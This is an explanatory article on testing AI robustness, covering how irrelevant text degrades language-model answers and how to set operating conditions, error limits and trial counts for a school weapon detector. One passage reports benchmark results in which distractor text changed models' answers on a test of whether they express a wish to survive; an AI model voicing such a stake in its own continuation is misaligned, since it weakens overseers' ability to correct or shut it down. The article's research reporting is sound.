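On three of the four benchmarks, adding pseudo-words lowered Mistral Large 3's accuracy by about 50 percentage points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, but by less than four points on average. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models that ran without reasoning. The small drops on Humanity's Last Exam are weaker evidence of stability, because a model that is right 5% of the time can lose at most five points.

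### How much of this is chance?

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model is right half the time, one batch of 20 answers may contain 12 right ones and the next only eight, which looks like a loss of 20 percentage points though nothing has changed. These chance differences mostly cancel in an average over many questions. They don't cancel in instability, where every difference is counted as positive, and they affect worst-tail degradation even more, because it is calculated from the unluckiest questions.

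Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high both measures would be from chance alone. They repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the same pool of answers to the bare question and treated one set as if it had come after pseudo-words. They then subtracted the resulting chance values from the observed ones, and the table shows the differences. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points, of which chance explained 10.6. For Mistral Large 3, it was 56.5 points, of which chance explained 9.2.

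Half of the observed figure for GPT-5.5 was noise, so the researchers ran a second check to see whether the rest was real. They used half of the answers to find the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. The loss for GPT-5.5 was 12.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 18.4. The effect is very probably real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about three. For Mistral Large 3 the loss was 51.8 points, which is large enough to show a clear problem even without a confidence interval.

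A model's instability can also understate how sensitive it is to a particular piece of text, because Δ is an average over all ten blocks of pseudo-words. If one block raises a question's accuracy by 40 points and another lowers it by 40, the two changes cancel before the researchers take the absolute value.

### Every model has its own weak questions

Zhang and colleagues found almost no sign that some questions are fragile for all models, so developers cannot simply collect such questions and test every new model on them. The average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, about one in six of the questions in one model's worst tenth were also in another model's worst tenth, compared with the one in ten expected by chance.

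Measurement noise can't explain the lack of correlation between models. When the researchers split a single model's answers in half, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.73 on average on MMLU-Pro, so each model's weak questions are fairly stable. Yet the correlation was only 0.01 even between a base version of Gemma, a small Google model, and the version Google had trained further to follow instructions. A developer who updates a model will have to repeat the test, because the old list of weak questions may no longer apply.

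Irrelevant text tended to change accuracy more on questions that the model had already answered sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but the correlation was modest (0.21) and this didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Ambiguous wording predicted neither the size nor the direction of the change.

Putting pseudo-words before a question can be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. In one published example, the question was to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Given only the question, GPT-5.4 first answered 19, then worked through the sum, got 20 and corrected itself. After pseudo-words, it also first answered 19, but then calculated that 11 plus 9 is 19 and kept that answer. This is a basic error for a model that can do much harder mathematics. About 62% of the new errors that the researchers classified for GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro were similar calculation errors. Pseudo-words can also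 improve an answer. When asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z given only the question, but correctly chose E after pseudo-words.

Shorter and more natural distractors had similar effects. Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to make GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 measurably unstable, and longer blocks generally caused more instability. The team also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages and with a conversation in which it had already answered 20 unrelated questions. The conversation caused the most instability. It is also the most realistic of these distractors, since anyone who asks unrelated questions in the same chat creates one.

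### Documents, chats and hard negatives

Six months earlier, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had reached a far more alarming conclusion in *Lost in the Noise*. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on eleven existing tests of question answering with retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use, and contains 2,766 questions in four versions. One has no distractor, one adds random documents, and one adds random chats between other people and a chatbot. The last adds "hard negatives", texts that resemble the question but don't help to answer it. Some of these came with the original tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote others, and the researchers filtered out any that changed the right answer or gave it away.

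They tested seven reasoning models and reported a "catastrophic performance drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models". This is not a fair summary of their results. The largest fall, 80.6%, belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, and it is not state of the art. The figure is also a fall in the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals.

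A harmonic mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. With hard negatives, the small model scored 0.8 on a test in which it had to use a shop's software to serve customers. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to about 0.49. This one score therefore pulls the harmonic mean down to 6.3, although nine of the eleven scores are above 9 and one is 61. Without the shop test, the harmonic mean would fall by about 51%. The arithmetic mean of all eleven scores falls by about 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

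| Model | Harmonic mean, without and with hard negatives | Fall | Arithmetic mean, without and with hard negatives | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 → 48.0 | 38% | 80.2 → 57.0 | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 → 50.2 | 30% | 75.4 → 59.8 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 → 6.3 | 81% | 48.5 → 26.8 | 45% |

There is a case for the harmonic mean, because somebody who needs a system to do all eleven things should care a great deal if it can't do one. But a reader who sees "80%" will imagine a leading model that fails four in five of the questions it used to get right, and no model in the study did anything like that. The larger models lost 21% to 29%, which is still a serious loss.

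Lee and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right, unless the test had its own rule for repeated attempts. For the tool-use tests, every attempt had to succeed. A model with an independent 50% chance of being right on each of eight attempts would score 99.6% under the first rule and 0.4% under the second. The first rule hides the kind of inconsistency seen in the pseudo-word experiment, because a question still counts as solved if it drops from eight right answers to one.

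Lee and colleagues write that random distractors are enough to make models misaligned, but their results table shows that the score drops they cite as evidence occurred with hard negatives. The scores come from BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. Random text lowered their scores by between four and ten points, to 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents and to 84.0 and 85.0 with random chats.

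The broader claim has some support. On a test of whether models express a wish to survive, random chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7, and random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 84.7 to 49.5. But DeepSeek R1 kept its perfect score with random documents, and "misalignment" seems a strong word for different choices on a multiple-choice test.

The most practically important finding concerns agents, systems in which a model works in several steps and can use tools. Lee and colleagues gave their models tools such as a document search and a calculator. These agents did better than the same models on their own when the questions were clean, but worse with any of the three kinds of distractor. The researchers suggest that the agents relied too heavily on their tools' output, carried wrong intermediate conclusions into later steps, and ran needless searches prompted by irrelevant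 text, which brought in more of it. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison shows only that the advantage reversed, and separating the causes would take further experiments. Such errors also do more harm when an agent can take irreversible actions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Irrelevant text barely affected average accuracy in the pseudo-word experiment but severely reduced performance in NoisyBench. Much of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. The larger falls in NoisyBench come from hard negatives, which are not obviously unrelated inputs. For the graduate-level science questions, the researchers deliberately used hard negatives that introduced conflicting information. Such a document might mislead a competent person, whereas a pseudo-word like "cfkywa" would not. The models also differ, since NoisyBench used reasoning models from 2025 and the pseudo-word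 experiment mostly used newer ones with reasoning turned off. In addition, a relative fall in a harmonic mean always looks larger than a change in percentage points.

Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. Pseudo-words lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and random documents lowered its score by 2.9 points in the one by Lee and colleagues. The results are similar, but this may be partly luck because the two teams used different reasoning settings and scoring rules. Random chats lowered the model's score on the same benchmark by 12.3 points, which fits the observation that unrelated conversations disturbed GPT-5.4 more than other kinds of text did.

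Text that has nothing to do with the question often has little effect on a strong model's average accuracy, though random chats can lower it more. Text that resembles the question lowers it much more. The averages in NoisyBench don't show how many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the pseudo-word results suggest there were probably many.

### Does longer reasoning help?

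Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect a mistake, and it helped in the pseudo-word experiment. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a low setting sharply reduced both instability and worst-tail degradation. Zhang and colleagues also prompted GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, to think step by step. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA, which mostly requires recalling facts rather than working out an answer.

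Going from medium to high reasoning didn't further reduce worst-tail degradation in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 had almost stopped making calculation errors, but it still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question from the one asked.

Gema and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, found cases in which longer reasoning made models less accurate. They told a model that it had, say, an apple and an orange, inserted up to five irrelevant statements full of numbers and probabilities, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, models were almost perfectly accurate. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distractors were snippets of computer code.

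The conclusions depend on how the researchers varied the length of the reasoning. In one set-up, they gave the model a budget and told it to think more or less hard. In another, they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and sorted them from shortest to longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy in the second set-up dropped from 70% among its shortest answers to 30% among its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget. Long reasoning may therefore not have caused R1's errors, since a model may write more because it has already made a mistake. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both set-ups, which is stronger evidence that length itself did harm. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier with the numerical distractors, and when the distractor was code, it did better with a larger budget.

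Lee and colleagues report that when the prompt contained distractors, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. They also found that the more a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less often they were right. The distractor may therefore cause both the length and the errors, in which case cutting the reasoning short wouldn't necessarily prevent the errors.

Two differences between the tests help reconcile these findings. Counting two pieces of fruit requires no reasoning, so extra reasoning can only make the answer worse. MMLU-Pro questions often do require some, and GPT-5.4's accuracy on the questions without distractors rose from 81.2% to 87.9% when its reasoning setting went from none to low. The distractors also differ. A model can do nothing with "jqesq", but if it keeps trying to use every number in the prompt, it will eventually find a use for a probability.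 Models did roughly this in the reasoning that Gema and colleagues examined, where they considered the simple answer, returned to the irrelevant details and ended up with a different answer.

Developers shouldn't treat any of these results as a general rule about reasoning. The models in the fruit test are from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. It is safer to test a system at the reasoning setting it will use, with the kind of irrelevant text it will receive, and to look at individual answers as well as the average.

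### How irrelevant words reach the answer

A language model holds a long list of numbers at each position in the text. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, so a sentence about one thing can affect an answer about another. Each head divides 100% of its attention among the positions available to it. To produce the next token, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

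Lee and colleagues found that a small Qwen model paid far more attention to the distractors in the fruit-counting test when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This suggests that attention to distractors may contribute to wrong answers, but it doesn't show that it does.

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) described contextual entrainment, in which a token becomes more probable merely because it has already appeared in the text, whether or not it is relevant. They also found that irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score of the right answer in all but one of their models. Related text could help. When they put a sentence about Russian being the main language of Russia before an unfinished sentence about the language of Argentina, a Llama model's predictions changed from "love" and "football" to "Spanish".

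Entrainment explains why an irrelevant word gains probability, but not why the right answer's score should fall. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to explain this in *The Intrusion Pathway*. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". They measured how the score for "Berlin" changed when they put different texts before that sentence.

| Text in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
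|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

In this example, a true statement about computers lowers the model's score for "Berlin" nearly as much as a false statement about Germany does. If all the other scores stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 in that score would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a tenth of what they were.

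Adding the sentence about computers barely changed the facts that the model associates with a country, which the researchers measured at the position of the country's name. But the model also built up similar associations around the word "Computers", and certain heads copied them to the last position, where the model computes its answer. Other heads, which select an answer of the right type, were mostly unaffected by the irrelevant words, but support for "Berlin" still fell.

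To find out where the support was lost, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head. For each example, they multiplied the share of the head's attention that went to the irrelevant text by the drop in the head's direct contribution to the right answer, or by zero if the contribution hadn't dropped. A head that gives 40% of its attention to the irrelevant text, and whose contribution to "Berlin" drops from 1.0 to 0.5, gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The researchers averaged these products over many examples and called the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

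They then split the output of each of these heads into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from everything else, mainly the question. The part from the irrelevant text promoted "Computers" and related words, but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The loss came from the other part, because the irrelevant sentence took up attention that the question used to get, so the question's words contributed less to the right answer. None of the twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads was among the heads responsible for contextual entrainment.

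This suggests a simple repair, which is to stop the intrusion heads from reading the extra text when the model computes its answer. Attention must still add up to 100%, so each head redistributes the share it would have given to the blocked text. If that share was 40%, the remaining 60% is scaled up to 100%, and everything the head takes from the question becomes 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67 times, as strong. The repair removes the material about computers and restores some of the question's weight without further training.

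Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual questions to choose about ten attention heads in each of four models, roughly 1% of the total. They left out heads that the model also needs for finding useful information in the text. They then blocked the same heads on two sets of arithmetic problems with distractors, a test of questions about Wikipedia articles and one about medical abstracts. This recovered between 48.5% and 63.3% of the accuracy lost to distractors, with an average of 57%. If distractors had reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, recovering 57% of the loss would raise it to about 71%.

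Blocking more heads made things worse. With twenty blocked, including some that also retrieve useful information, the average recovery was only 30.5%. The researchers recovered 97.6% by replacing all the numbers at the last position in one layer with those from a run without distractors. This has no practical use, because anyone who can run the model on a clean prompt doesn't need the repair, but it shows that most of the damage passes through a place that researchers can locate.

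It is much less clear how far the explanation extends. The four models have about seven or eight billion parameters, date from 2023 or 2024, and are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or to reason. The pseudo-word experiment gives some reason for caution, because further training made the Gemma and Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues tested less stable, and in Gemma it changed which questions were affected. Outside researchers can't try the repair on GPT-5.5, because the repair requires access to the model's internal attention.

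The theory also does not yet explain why pseudo-words improve some answers. They improved some about as much as they damaged others, but intrusion heads are defined as heads that contribute less to the right answer. Perhaps weakening the question's influence sometimes weakens a wrong answer too, but this is a guess.

Even if the repair worked on every model, somebody would still have to mark which part of the prompt is the context to block, and the method can't tell whether that part is relevant. Marking it is easy in a test set with known distractors, but when an assistant has retrieved twenty documents, two of which contain the answer, most of the difficulty is in deciding which ones matter.

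## Setting the operating conditions and testing across them

Whether a system is robust depends on the conditions it has to handle and how many errors its users can tolerate, so a developer should settle both before testing. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to choose conditions and error limits that the system already meets. For the school's program, the developer writes down the operating conditions, sets limits on errors, chooses what to change in the inputs, decides how to break down the results, and works out how many trials are needed to support the claim that the program is robust.

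### Writing down the operating conditions

Operating conditions are the stated range of places, users, inputs and environments in which a system is meant to work. They are useful only if somebody can check them. "Good lighting" is too vague, but anyone with a light meter can check for "at least 10 lux". A short list for the school might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the range | Outside the range |
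|---|---|---|
| Light | At least 10 lux where the person is standing | Unlit parts of the grounds |
| Size | Object at least 40 pixels long in the image | Anything that looks smaller |
| View | At least half of the object visible | Weapons in bags, under coats or off camera |
| Weather | Rain, fog and falling snow | Snow or dirt covering the lens |
| Activity | Lessons, breaks, matches and evening events | Rehearsals with prop weapons |
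| Equipment | The school's cameras and the installed version of the program | New cameras, or video that other software has compressed |

The right-hand column lists the conditions the program does not cover. A written exclusion could not have stopped the Nashville shooting, but it lets a school know in advance that it needs some other protection against guns the cameras can't see. It also makes it harder for a developer to pass a test by narrowing the range of conditions. If the developer moves dusk to the right-hand column, the school can see that the program won't cover pupils going home in December.

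The ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing describes two ways to find the entries. A developer can break down the intended use, for example by dividing a self-driving car's surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions, or work back from failures in the field to a condition that nobody had listed. At the school, the developer would identify snow the first way, before the first winter, but would probably learn about the clarinet only from a false alert. AESIA adds foreseeable misuse to the list, which here might be a head teacher using the program to look for phones.

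The equipment row is easy to forget. AESIA recommends measuring robustness on hardware with the same memory, speed and numerical accuracy as the final system. If the developer tests the program on a large server and then installs a compressed copy on a small computer beside the cameras, the test results may not apply to the copy.

### Turning harm into acceptance limits

False alerts and missed weapons do different kinds of harm, so each needs its own limit. Suppose the school decides that its staff can review two false alerts a day without starting to ignore them. The program makes 200,000 judgements a day on harmless objects, so at most one in 100,000 of those judgements can be wrong. If the cameras run every day, that allows 730 false alerts a year.

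Suppose also that one real weapon appears each year and that the program detects 95% of weapons. The expected number of true alerts is then 0.95 a year, and the share of alerts that are true is

0.95 / (0.95 + 730) ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Only about one alert in 770 is real, even though the program makes a hundredth as many false alerts as the version that was wrong about one object in a thousand. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. If one person spends five minutes on each, the school spends about 61 hours a year on false alerts, which it may accept. If every alert brought armed police, they would make 730 needless visits a year, and the limit would be far too loose.

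For half of its alerts to be true, the program could make no more than about one false alert a year, or one error in 77 million judgements. No affordable test could show that the alerts are reliable enough for a school to act on without checking.

The developer also has to choose a measure that reflects these harms. AESIA cautions against relying on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which the pneumonia study used, when one class is much rarer than the other. Even with an AUC of 0.9999, on average one harmless object in 10,000 scores higher than a weapon, or about 20 objects a day at the school.

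AESIA gives the example of a system that helps the police detect false complaints. The agency considers it especially serious to classify a true complaint as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. A single limit on total errors would let a developer accept a few more of these errors in order to avoid a larger number of harmless ones. The school has a similar reason to set a separate limit for gross errors. Two false alerts a day over realistic toy pistols may be tolerable, but two a day over lunchboxes would suggest the program has learned the wrong thing.

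### Choosing what to change

The most realistic test data come from the conditions in which the system will be used. The developer can collect footage from the school at dusk, in rain and during evening events, and treat each set as a slice, a part of the test data that shares one condition. But slices differ in more than one way. Evening images are darker, but they also show more adults and more winter coats, so if detection falls, the developer can't tell why from this slice alone.

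The ISO/IEC draft suggests isolating the cause of a failure with minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the condition under test. For example, an actor could carry the same replica gun past the same camera at noon and at dusk. The draft also requires developers to test each perturbation separately where possible and then test meaningful combinations, because a program that works in rain or at dusk may still fail in rain at dusk. Ten perturbations make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so developers have to pick the combinations that are likely or dangerous.

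Synthetic changes cost much less than hiring actors. Software can darken or blur thousands of images, or add noise to them, in minutes. It can also swap letters or reword sentences in text.

The largest part of a weapon detector's test should be inputs that ought to produce no alert, such as lunchboxes, clarinets, crisp packets, empty corridors and the static from a broken camera. *Statement 28* of the Australian government's AI standard requires agencies to do this kind of negative testing, which means feeding the system incorrect or harmful inputs. It also requires fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose. At the school, a tester could unplug a camera, freeze its picture or send the program a damaged file, and see whether anybody receives an alert.

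### ImageNet-C and its successors

ImageNet-C is the best-known collection of synthetic changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it, using damaged copies of the test photographs from ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. The main score uses 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity, so a classifier is tested on 75 damaged copies of every photograph.

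Some corruptions are harder than others. To put them on one scale, an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), compares each network with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the network's error rates at the five levels and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's, then

corruption error = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅).

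The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%.

Suppose that a network misclassifies 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80% of foggy images at the five levels, while AlexNet misclassifies 64, 72, 80, 88 and 96%. The network's corruption error is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 300/400, or 75%. Its average error rate on the foggy images is 60%.

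The 2018 version also defines a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged images. If that rate is 24% for the new network and 44% for AlexNet, the calculation is

(300 − 5 × 24) / (400 − 5 × 44) = 180 / 180 = 100%.

The new network makes fewer errors in fog only because it makes fewer errors in all conditions. Fog raises its error rate by 36 percentage points on average, the same increase as for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks, where relative corruption robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and the later, more accurate ResNet family.

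For steady performance, the relative figure is the more useful of the two, but plain error rates are easier to interpret than either. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error rate alongside the mCE. It also notes that researchers had processed images slightly differently for the same benchmark, so small differences between published scores may mean little.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C, but usually alongside newer collections. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) tests classifiers on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ with ten further corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC with twelve that imitate real distortions in three dimensions. It also applies the 15 original corruptions to a newer set of photographs. It tests programs that locate objects in a picture, as the school's must, on COCO-C, a damaged version of a standard object-detection set. Its main measure for classifying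 damaged images is still the mCE.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer serves its original purpose, which was to test how classifiers handle kinds of image damage they have never seen. Many current models learned from huge collections of web images that contain a lot of blur, noise and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't show whether such a model can handle unfamiliar damage or has seen this damage before.

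Their replacement has six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the scores varied much more than on ImageNet-C, where the better models' scores had levelled off. They also showed the images to 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas in the past people had coped better with unfamiliar damage.

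LAION-C is harder for the models, which is part of the evidence that it is less familiar to them. But an image can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed its content. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the statistical features of the image sets. LAION-C was further from a large web collection than ImageNet-C was, at a distance of about 70 compared with 40.

LAION-C is a better test of whether a model can handle the unknown, but it isn't a better acceptance test for the school, because the program will certainly encounter fog and blur but never a corridor that looks like a mosaic. Training data full of fog are an advantage here if they help the program handle fog well.

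### Tests without labelled answers

The school has far more footage than anyone could label. A stability test, also called an invariance test, needs no labels and can still give a lower bound on the error rate.

Suppose the developer takes 10,000 unlabelled images from the school's cameras and makes a slightly darker copy of each. The correct verdict is the same for an image and its copy, so if the program's verdicts on them differ, at least one is wrong. If they differ in 300 of the pairs, at least 300 of the 20,000 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 1.5%. In general, if the verdicts differ in a share *f* of the pairs, the average error rate over originals and copies is at least *f* / 2. The test gives no upper limit on the error rate, because matching verdicts may also be wrong.

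The same method works for text. The ISO/IEC draft describes a test in which the tester adds a random web address to the end of a social media post and checks that the output doesn't change. In a related test, the tester predicts the direction of a change. If a program rates how positive a text is, adding a cheerful sentence should not make the program much less confident that the text is positive. The school also needs a test of this kind, in which the verdict has to change when a replica gun replaces the umbrella in an actor's hand. A program that calls everything harmless will fail this test.

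The December 2025 revision of AESIA's guide describes an invariance test for its system that detects false complaints. The concern is that a few keywords could cause the system to misclassify a complaint. The developer selects equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false, and takes a broad list of ordinary Spanish words. The developer then generates new versions of each complaint by randomly changing 5% of its words, and compares the system's outputs for the originals and the new versions.

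This takes little effort to run and repeat, but a randomly chosen word can be important to the meaning. If "stabbed" becomes "greeted", or a "not" disappears, perhaps the verdict should change. The tester therefore has to read the pairs in which the verdict changed, or leave the words that carry the accusation unchanged. The equal numbers ensure that the test covers both kinds of error, but they don't match the mix at a police station, so the results can't show what share of the system's "false" verdicts would be wrong there. In its example, AESIA also doesn't specify how many changed verdicts are too many.

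AESIA's second check compares the system's verdicts with those of a function based on how often certain words occur in true and false complaints. Agreement with this function is weak evidence of quality, because a system that judged complaints by their vocabulary alone would agree with it very well. Such reliance on keywords is the fault that the first test was meant to find.

When testing a language model, the tester should first submit the unchanged text several times, because the answer may vary by chance, as it did in the pseudo-word experiment. Only changes beyond that variation count against the model.

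### Reporting by slice

Suppose the program detects 98% of weapons by day and 68% at night. Its overall detection rate depends on what share of the weapons appear at night.

| | Detection | Share of cases, mostly daytime use | Share of cases, many evening events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Night | 68% | 10% | 40% |
| Average detection | | 95% | 86% |

If a tenth of the cases occur at night, the average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95%, which just meets the school's limit, but the program misses almost one weapon in three at night. If the school holds more evening events and the share of cases at night rises to four tenths, the average falls to 86% even though the program has not changed.

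In a similar case from the ISO/IEC draft, a speech recogniser is designed for equal numbers of men and women, but in one place 80% of its users are men. If it recognises one group's speech more accurately than the other's, its performance there will differ from the published figure. A developer who reports results for each group separately lets buyers work out the average for their own mix of users.

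The school should therefore apply its 95% limit to day and night separately. It can't do this for every combination of conditions. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, five camera positions and six types of object make 360 combinations, and most would contain too few images to support any conclusion. The draft allows developers to divide the test data into groups but requires them to justify the division. It is best to choose the groups before seeing the results, because someone who looks through 360 small groups will always find a few with terrible results by chance, and someone who chooses the groups afterwards can hide conditions in which the system really does perform badly.

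### How many trials are enough

A test without a single failure doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the program fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

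*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a test of *n* trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 3 / *n*. At any higher rate, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

To claim that fewer than one in 10,000 musical instruments will set off an alert, the developer needs about 30,000 trials with instruments, none of which sets off an alert. Supporting the school's overall limit of one false alert in 100,000 judgements takes about 300,000 trials without a false alert. By the same rule, makers of self-driving cars must cover very long distances before they can support a claim about rare crashes.

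A clean test is a demanding standard, however. A program with a true rate of exactly one in 100,000 would get through 300,000 trials without an error only about 5% of the time. Even one that is ten times better would fail the test about a quarter of the time. A sensible plan allows for a few failures and makes the test longer:

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to claim under 1 in 10,000 |
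|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / *n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / *n* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 / *n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 / *n* | 77,500 |

The developer has to choose the row before the test begins. If the developer extends the test after each failure until the program passes, the program has had extra chances and the 95% figure no longer holds.

Testing for missed weapons takes far fewer trials because the limit is looser. Sixty staged trials without a miss are enough to claim a miss rate below 5%. But a program that detects 98% of weapons would detect all sixty only about 30% of the time, so it is worth planning for more trials here too. The developer also needs a separate set of trials for each slice that has a limit, because trials at noon don't show how well the program works at midnight.

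### How good test results can mislead

The 3 / *n* rule accounts only for chance in sampling. It can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing, as tests using synthetic corruptions sometimes do. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared performance on synthetic changes with performance on differences that arise naturally between sets of photographs. Robustness to the synthetic changes was "at most weakly predictive" of robustness to the natural differences. Only training on more varied data improved robustness to several of the natural differences at once.

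That result is six years old and concerns the classifiers of its time. Later findings are mixed. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, cites research on several newer test sets in which training on artificially altered images helped with some real changes, but no method helped with all of them. For the school, the practical answer is to collect a few hundred real images at dusk and compare the program's accuracy on them with its accuracy on artificially darkened ones. If accuracy drops about as much on both, the developer has some reason to trust tests on the darkened images; otherwise, only the results on real images are reliable.

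Synthetic changes can also make a program look worse than it is. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. A program that can't find a gun under solid static hasn't made a gross error, since a guard couldn't find it either. The tester should show people a sample of the damaged images and drop the severity levels at which people also fail.

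Reusing one test set creates false confidence more slowly. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of the program, all with a true false-alarm rate exactly at the limit, and each version has a 5% chance of a clean test. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be 64%. Results on a fixed test set are not independent, but the developer can do something worse by correcting the program's errors on exactly the images that the last version got wrong.

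*Surface Variations*, the 2018 version of the ImageNet-C paper, tried to prevent this by forbidding developers to train on any of the 75 corruptions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks trained on ImageNet-C or similar alterations became too closely fitted to particular types of corruption. That work concerns training on the test's conditions, and retesting on the same images probably does less harm. Still, keeping a second test set unused until the final version is ready takes little effort. Under the ISO/IEC draft, developers should make the content of the test data independent of the training data as far as is practical. A new photograph of a bag that was in the training data doesn't meet this standard.

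Dependent trials do the most damage to the claim about rare errors. The school's cameras produce 300,000 judgements in a day and a half, but even a weekend without errors may not prove that the program meets its limit. Suppose those judgements concern 1,500 bags, each of which the program judged 200 times as its owner walked through the building. If the program always gives the same verdict on the same bag, the test has only 1,500 trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is one in 500 instead of one in 100,000. In reality the verdicts on one bag will vary a little, so the correct bound is somewhere in between, probably closer to one in 500.

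Published benchmarks look larger than they are for the same reason. LAION-C's more than 130,000 images are 30 distorted versions of each of 4,368 photographs, and the 58,000 arithmetic problems in the study by Shi and colleagues came from 100 originals. Such variants are very useful for finding which changes cause errors, but they can't replace new photographs or problems. To support a claim about rare errors at the school, the developer should count different objects, people and days, and treat all the frames of one bag on one walk as a single trial.

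Benchmark averages, like the school's, can hide poor performance under particular conditions. When *SwordBench* tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, accuracy fell consistently at the second-highest severity for only two of 19 corruptions, Gaussian noise and shot noise. Both look like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. If a model classified 80% of images correctly under the other 17 corruptions and 30% under these two, its average would still be about 75%. A school relying on that average would not learn about the problem until the first dark evening.

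The choice of corruptions also affects the average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap when networks that perform well on one also tend to perform well on the other. A benchmark with several overlapping corruptions gives their shared difficulty too much weight. If three of 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, one fix for noise improves the results that make up a fifth of the score, and a developer can raise a program's ranking without improving its performance in fog.

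### What Japan's AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to check

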